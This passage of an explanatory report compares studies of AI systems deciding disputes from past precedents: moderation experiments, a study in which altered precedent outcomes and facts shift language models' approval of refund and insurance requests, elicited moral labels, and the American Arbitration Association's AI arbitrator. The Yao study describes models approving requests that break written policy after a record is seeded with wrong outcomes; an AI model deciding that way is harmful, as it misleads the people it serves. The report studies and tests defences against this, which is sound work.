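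Chen and Zhang compared this procedure with decisions based on written rules, in two tasks. The first was to decide whether to keep or remove comments in three Reddit forums, about video games, the coronavirus and whether people have behaved badly. The second was to rate how toxic a social media post is, from 1 to 5, as a particular group of people would. GPT-4 Turbo did both tasks, while 35 Reddit users did only the first and 60 crowdworkers did only the second. A decision about a comment counted as accurate if it matched what the forum's moderators had done, and a toxicity rating did if it matched the group's average rating, rounded to a whole number.

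| Group whose decisions the system had to match | Gain over written rules, language model | Gain over written rules, people |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity: people who often see toxic posts but have not been targets | 23.6 points | 16.7 points |
| Toxicity: people who have also been targets | 20.8 points | 19.1 points |
| Coronavirus forum | 23.9 points | 23.3 points |
| Games forum | 32.9 points | 16.0 points |
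| Forum on whether people have behaved badly | 10.6 points, not significant | 3.3 points, not significant |

These gains in agreement are large. Chen and Zhang chose forums where neither outcome dominated, so the gains don't come from learning that moderators keep most comments. The language model's four gains would remain statistically significant after a standard correction for testing five groups at once, but most of the people's gains would not. The coronavirus result for people depends on a single batch of ten comments.

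After reviewing the past cases, the people in the experiment also said what they themselves would decide, whatever the precedents implied. In the four groups where binding precedents had helped, these free decisions were not significantly closer to the record than decisions by people who had read only the rules. So reading the cases did not noticeably teach people to judge as the community does. The gain appeared when the precedents, rather than the participants, determined the final decision. This is fine if the aim is agreement, but it doesn't support the hope that precedents improve a decider's judgment.

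The forum about bad behaviour showed the reverse. Free decisions beat the rules by 20 points, and binding ones showed no clear gain. Chen and Zhang suggest that its moderators were more lenient, even with ambiguous comments, which may have left less for precedents to clarify. They did not test free decisions with the language model because the full set of precedents was too long for its input. Current models could fit them, so someone could now run that test.

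The results are of limited use to the co-operative because Chen and Zhang drew the test cases at random from the same communities as the precedents. This measures performance on similar cases, not on a new kind of case like the first camera. Some of the "past" decisions may even have come after the comment under review. The score also measures only agreement with moderators, so if they had wrongly removed a certain kind of comment for years, the procedure would have scored well by removing more of them.

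The written rules were also a weak baseline in the toxicity task. Both groups got the same general guidelines, which could not convey what either group meant by a 3, while past ratings could. The experiment did not compare cases with rules written for a particular group, or with cases and rules combined. A committee choosing between cases and rules for its own building would want to see both comparisons.

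The committee would not need many precedents for each dispute. In simulations with fewer than 15 retrieved cases, accuracy levelled off at about three cases in one group and five in another, but was still rising at ten in the games forum. With one or three cases, results were erratic in some groups.

### Borderline requests with altered precedents

Cases drawn at random include many easy ones. In *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied close calls instead. They gave a language model a written policy, a request such as a refund or an insurance claim, and three past cases. They then changed either the recorded outcomes or the facts of the past cases and kept the request the same.

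Their main set has 65 requests under paraphrases of nine real policies, including Airbnb's refund policy and Apple's warranty. Another 34 requests fall under the policies of invented shops and insurers. To find borderline requests, the researchers had one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, decide each candidate four times without past cases, and kept those it sometimes approved and sometimes denied. The past cases were copies of the request with a few details changed. Each request had one group of three past cases whose facts supported approval under the policy, and another group of three whose facts supported denial.

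In one example, a customer wants a refund from Steam, an online games shop, because an update removed a game's advertised co-operative mode. The customer bought the game nine days ago and has played it for three hours. Under its policy, Steam promises refunds for games bought in the last 14 days and played for less than two hours, and decides other requests at its discretion. The three past customers had the same complaint but much weaker claims. One wanted a refund for in-game currency, which the policy excludes, another had been banned for cheating, and the third had played for 120 hours.

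DeepSeek approved the request in one of six tries without past cases, and in none when it was given three past cases with the outcome DENY. When the researchers changed those outcomes to APPROVE, DeepSeek approved the request every time and cited the "similar past cases" as a reason.

Across all the requests, changing DENY to APPROVE in the past cases raised the approval rate of every model tested. For the invented policies, the rate rose by 53.7 percentage points with DeepSeek, 31.2 with GPT-5.6 Luna and 30.9 with Claude Haiku 5.5. For the real policies, it rose by 41.7 points with DeepSeek and 32.7 with Luna. The effect extended beyond difficult requests. Luna decided 45 of the 65 requests the same way in all six tries without past cases, and changing the recorded outcomes still moved its approval rate on those requests by 27.2 points.

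The facts of the past cases had the opposite effect. The table shows how often DeepSeek approved requests under the real policies. Without past cases, it approved 55.1%.

| Outcome recorded in the three past cases | Past facts support approval | Past facts support denial |
|---|---|---|
| APPROVE | 44.1% | 73.6% |
| None shown | 33.1% | 59.2% |
| DENY | 5.6% | 28.7% |

When the past cases had no outcomes, approval was 26 points lower with strong cases, whose facts supported approval, than with weak cases, whose facts supported denial. The gap was 21 points for Luna. Most of the gap came from the strong cases, which lowered approval by 22.3 points compared with a search that returned nothing. The weak cases raised approval by 6.7 points, which could be chance.

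Some of the influence of the recorded outcomes is reasonable. If a shop really did refund someone who had played for 120 hours, it would be unfair to refuse someone who had played for three. In Horty's reason model, a decision-maker who has granted a weaker claim must also grant a stronger one, and one who has denied a stronger claim must also deny a weaker one. The extremes of the table fit this model, since DeepSeek approved requests most often when the shop seemed to have approved weaker ones, and least often when it seemed to have denied stronger ones. But the models were told to apply the written policy, and some of those supposed approvals clearly violated it.

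The effect of the correctly recorded cases is harder to justify. Approving a stronger request or denying a weaker one doesn't determine how to decide a request in between, so approval of customers' borderline requests should have stayed near 55%, the rate with no record. Instead, it fell to 44.1% with accurate approvals on record and to 28.7% with accurate denials. The reason model fits these cases only roughly, because the near-copies were not always simply stronger or weaker.

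The model may have approved fewer requests beside strong cases because the comparison exposed real weaknesses. For example, three hours of play stands out next to three people who played for under two hours. To check this, the researchers had three people judge 40 of the requests using only the written policy. If the strong cases mainly exposed real weaknesses, approval should have dropped mostly on requests these people would deny. It dropped by 24.6 points on requests they would approve and 23.3 points on requests they would deny. With about 20 requests in each group, the true difference between these drops could still be more than 20 points in either direction. But strong past cases clearly made the model less likely to approve requests that people would have approved.

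Yao and colleagues offer two explanations. The model may notice what the request lacks compared with the strong cases and count that against the request, even if the policy doesn't make it decisive. Or the strong cases may raise the model's standard, just as an average essay looks worse after three excellent ones. Past cases that are strong for unrelated reasons would help distinguish these explanations, because such cases wouldn't show what the request lacks, but the experiment included too few of them.

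Case law grounding partly avoids this problem, since the model only judges which precedents are relevant, and their outcomes determine the decision. But it has no protection against wrong outcomes, because each selected precedent counts as a vote whether or not its outcome was correct.

### When the precedents are less similar

A refund desk may see the same complaint every day, so its record may well contain near-copies of a new request, but the co-operative's record will rarely have one for a new dispute. Yao and colleagues therefore ran DeepSeek on the same 65 requests with a record of near-copies of a different request under the same policy. The effect of changing the recorded outcomes fell from 42.7 points to 9.0 and was no longer clearly distinguishable from zero. The effect of the facts changed much less, from −29.0 to −22.3 points.

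A wrongly recorded ruling on a terrier probably won't have much influence on a dispute about drilling, which is reassuring for the committee. But loosely related rulings may still make a resident's request look weak by comparison, even when the rulings' outcomes are hidden.

The researchers also tested 72 requests that DeepSeek had mostly found easy. Changing the precedents' outcomes moved approval by only 4.0 points, just short of statistical significance. That test again used another request's precedents, so it doesn't show whether near-copies would affect decisions on easy requests. Having DeepSeek reason at length before answering reduced the effect of near-copies from 55.1 points to 37.5, though part of the reduction may be because it became stricter in general.

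One small test measured whether past cases make decisions more accurate. It used 24 invented requests whose answers follow from a single step of arithmetic, such as counting the days since a purchase. DeepSeek answered 79.9% correctly without past cases, 93.8% with three correctly recorded cases, and 81.2% when the recorded outcomes were reversed. The planned comparison was between correct and reversed outcomes, and the 12.5-point difference was not statistically clear. The result is still encouraging for the use of past cases, but the test did not require weighing values such as safety and privacy against each other.

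The main reason for caution about all these results is that the researchers or DeepSeek wrote the near-copies for the experiment, whereas a real search can return only what is in the record. The requests were also selected as borderline by DeepSeek's standards, and a different model might have led to a different selection.

### Re-deciding the stored cases

If wrong outcomes can mislead a system, checking them first might help. Yao and colleagues used a second model call to decide retrieved cases from their facts alone, then replaced the stored outcomes with the new decisions before DeepSeek saw the cases. They tried four versions, using either DeepSeek or Claude Haiku as the checker and separately checking either every retrieved case or only some, such as those where the checker was unsure.

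The test used 468 past cases and the 34 borderline requests under invented policies. The researchers picked a quarter of the past cases at random and reversed their outcomes. Their goal, set in advance, was to reduce the influence of wrong outcomes by at least 70%, but none of the versions reached it. The estimated reductions were between 31% and 50%, and all were uncertain enough that there may have been no improvement.

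But the planned measure also counted mistakes that the checker makes even when every stored outcome is correct. A further analysis, not planned in advance, counted only movement towards the reversed outcomes in the store.

| What DeepSeek saw | Movement, wrong outcomes at random | Movement, wrong outcomes in the cases a search ranks highest |
|---|---|---|
| Stored outcomes | 18.3 points | 40.2 points |
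| Outcomes re-decided by a checker | −2.0 to 5.9 points | 4.9 to 9.8 points |
| Facts with no outcomes | 2.9 points | 16.7 points |
| Stored outcomes, with the majority of four answers | 17.6 points | 43.1 points |

So checking probably removed most of the damage from wrong records, though it added some errors of its own. Hiding the outcomes worked about as well when the mistakes were random. Asking DeepSeek four times and taking the majority answer did not help, because all four answers were based on the same wrong outcomes.

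The experiment also included 44 requests that the written rules settled. DeepSeek got 89.4% right without past cases and 94.7% with them, even though a quarter of the stored outcomes were wrong. When the past cases were shown without their outcomes, it got 96.2% right. So the improvement may not have come from the outcomes, and past cases may help partly by drawing attention to the facts that matter.

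Re-deciding past cases would work less well for the co-operative than for a refund desk, which has a written policy that a checker can compare stored outcomes with. The committee's norms are mostly unwritten, so a checker re-deciding the guard-dog case would have to rely on its own initial training. If it disagreed with the committee, it could not tell whether the clerk had made a mistake or the building had an unusual norm. In the second case, changing the ruling would remove the local knowledge that the record was supposed to add.

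### Labels without people

Models may learn enough moral judgment in pretraining that they don't need human rulings. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) tested this in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* by having models label moral cases themselves, using Internal Coherence Maximization, a method that looks for labels that make sense together.

Imagine giving a model the co-operative's 200 disputes with the rulings blanked out. A program fills in a few outcomes at random, then has the model propose outcomes for the others and reconsider earlier ones. It keeps a change if it raises the total, over all labelled disputes, of

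ln *P*(this dispute's outcome | its facts and all the other labelled disputes)

where *P* is the probability the model gives that outcome. The program also penalises contradictions, such as ranking A above B and B above A. Sometimes it keeps a change that lowers the score, so that it doesn't get stuck with a poor early guess. At the end, developers can fine-tune the model on the labels it has produced.

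Alizadeh and colleagues had four models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, label 2,024 judgments from the Norm Bank, the collection used to train Delphi, and questions from four parts of the ETHICS collection. On the Norm Bank sample, the models' labels matched the human ones at least 81% of the time. Models fine-tuned on model-generated labels slightly outperformed models fine-tuned on human labels in three of four cases. On ETHICS, fine-tuning on either kind of label gave similar results for most kinds of question.

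If a model can produce nearly the same labels without help, a record of everyday moral judgments adds little to what it already knows.

Human judgments are still needed, though. The models had learned from a large amount of human writing, which may have included parts of the Norm Bank and ETHICS, since both had been public for years. Alizadeh and colleagues also measured success by agreement with human labels, so they still needed a record of human judgments as the standard. The comparison with human labels may not be quite fair either, because according to the paper, the human labels were used to train chat versions of the models, while the elicited labels were used to train versions that had only been pretrained.

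Coherence also cannot identify a community's norms by itself. "Everyone must be quiet after ten" and "everyone except former committee members must be quiet after ten" are both coherent, and the method will favour whichever is more natural for the model. The method works only when the model already represents the concept clearly. It would not uncover a custom such as leaving the courtyard to the children until six.

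Results were weakest when the questions required comparing outcomes. For everyday moral judgments in ETHICS, the method raised the smallest Llama model's accuracy from 65% to 86%. For the utilitarian questions, which ask which of two situations is more pleasant, it raised accuracy only from 52% to 60% (guessing would get about 50%). The largest Llama model reached 82% on these questions. Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the weaker results to the difficulty of weighing trade-offs. If they are right, elicited labels would be least useful for conflicts between values, although judging which situation is more pleasant is not much like settling a dispute between neighbours.

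Elicited labels might avoid the prejudices in human labels. The researchers tested the models on the 8,094 statements about human rights that had been used to test Delphi. The method cut the average error rate to 4.1%, from 12.0% for models that had only been pretrained and 9.9% for chat models. But Delphi, which learned from human judgments, had rejected only 1.3% of the statements. Although the models and the scoring differ too much for a direct comparison, these figures are not evidence that elicited labels are less biased than a good record of human judgments.

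In a larger test, the researchers used elicited labels for 4,000 cases to start training a model that scores moral judgments, then used it to label the rest of about 199,000 examples. The final version was 71% to 75% accurate, close to the accuracy of a model trained on human labels. A developer short of money might well accept that result, but the committee already has its rulings and would save nothing by replacing them with a model's labels.

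### The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator

The American Arbitration Association uses its past rulings in an AI arbitrator for real disputes. According to its announcement, *AAA-ICDR® to Launch AI-Native Arbitrator, Transforming Dispute Resolution* (2025), it trained the system on more than 1,500 construction awards (the rulings that end an arbitration) and refined it with examples labelled by experts. The announcement does not specify whether "trained" means fine-tuning.

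Both sides submit documents to the American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator, which summarises their claims and evidence for them to correct. It then analyses the main issues and drafts an award. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, changes it if necessary and issues the final award. According to the product page, *AI Arbitrator*, the parties never see the draft or the analysis of the issues. They therefore can't tell how much of the award came from the system.

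The American Arbitration Association's launch announcement, *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025), limits the tool to two-party construction disputes that need no hearing, and both parties must agree to use it. The organisation promised to add other industries and larger claims in 2026, but in September of that year Mondaq's *Keeping Up With The Machines* (2026) still described only construction disputes decided on documents alone. The American Arbitration Association (2026) has also introduced a simulator for commercial disputes, but it only gives one party a non-binding prediction.

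The organisation considers the tool "not suitable" for more complex or subjective disputes, such as those with live witnesses, according to the law firm Dechert's *Arbitration* (2026). A dispute over whether a builder finished the contracted work may involve difficult facts, but it seldom involves a conflict between safety and privacy, so even excellent results in such disputes would be little evidence of how well the tool would handle the doorbell camera case.

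No accuracy results are available so far. The launch announcement claims that starting with a narrow kind of case allowed the organisation to test and validate accuracy, but neither it nor the product page gives a figure or compares the system with the same model without the 1,500 awards. The tool had not issued its first award as of March 2026, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026).

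The available figures are about cost and speed, so they don't show whether the past awards improved the system's decisions. The product page advertises savings of 35 to 45% in cost and 20 to 25% in time, and calls them early results. The National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026) more cautiously describes potential savings suggested by early testing. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* reports a different claim from the organisation, that a case could take 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75, which would be a time saving of 40 to 50%.

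To test whether training on past awards helps an AI system that drafts arbitration awards, researchers could hold back some of the awards during training, then compare the system's decisions on those cases with decisions by the same model without the training. Arbitrators could also decide some new cases without seeing a draft. Outsiders would have trouble running such tests because arbitration awards are often confidential, as Gorer (2026) notes in *AI Arbitration*. Counting how often arbitrators leave the system's draft awards unchanged would be a weaker test because, according to Gorer, people who review a machine's recommendation tend to accept it even when it may contain errors.

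### The comparisons side by side

The table lists what each comparison measured and which meaning of "better" it relates to. None of the experiments involved asking the people affected whether they accepted the decisions.

| Comparison | Kind of case | Measure | Result | Meaning of "better" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and Zhang: language model with binding precedents or written rules | Comments and posts drawn at random from the same communities | Match with moderators' decisions or a group's average rating | Up 20.8 to 32.9 points in four of five groups | Agreement |
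| Chen and Zhang: people with binding precedents or written rules | Same kinds of case | Same | Up 16.0 to 23.3 points in the same four groups | Agreement |
| Chen and Zhang: people who read precedents but decided freely, or read written rules | Same kinds of case | Same | No significant gain in those four groups; up 20 points in the fifth | Agreement |
| Yao and colleagues: past outcomes changed from DENY to APPROVE | Borderline requests with near-copies as precedents | Approval rate | Up 31 to 54 points | None; measures influence |
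| Yao and colleagues: past facts that support approval or denial, with no outcomes shown | Borderline requests with near-copies as precedents | Approval rate | 21 to 26 points lower beside facts that support approval | None; measures influence |
| Yao and colleagues: correctly recorded past cases or none | Requests that need one step of arithmetic | Match with the calculated answer | 93.8% with past cases, 79.9% without | Rightness under written rules |
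| Yao and colleagues: re-decided or stored outcomes | Borderline requests, with a quarter of stored outcomes wrong | Influence of wrong outcomes shown | Down an estimated 31 to 50%, short of the 70% goal | Consistency despite errors in the record |
| Alizadeh and colleagues: fine-tuning on elicited or human labels | Everyday moral judgments and ETHICS questions | Match with human labels | About equal, sometimes slightly better with elicited labels | Agreement |
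| American Arbitration Association: AI arbitrator or ordinary arbitration | Documents-only construction disputes | Cost and time | Claimed savings of 35 to 45% and 20 to 25%; no accuracy figure | None; measures efficiency |
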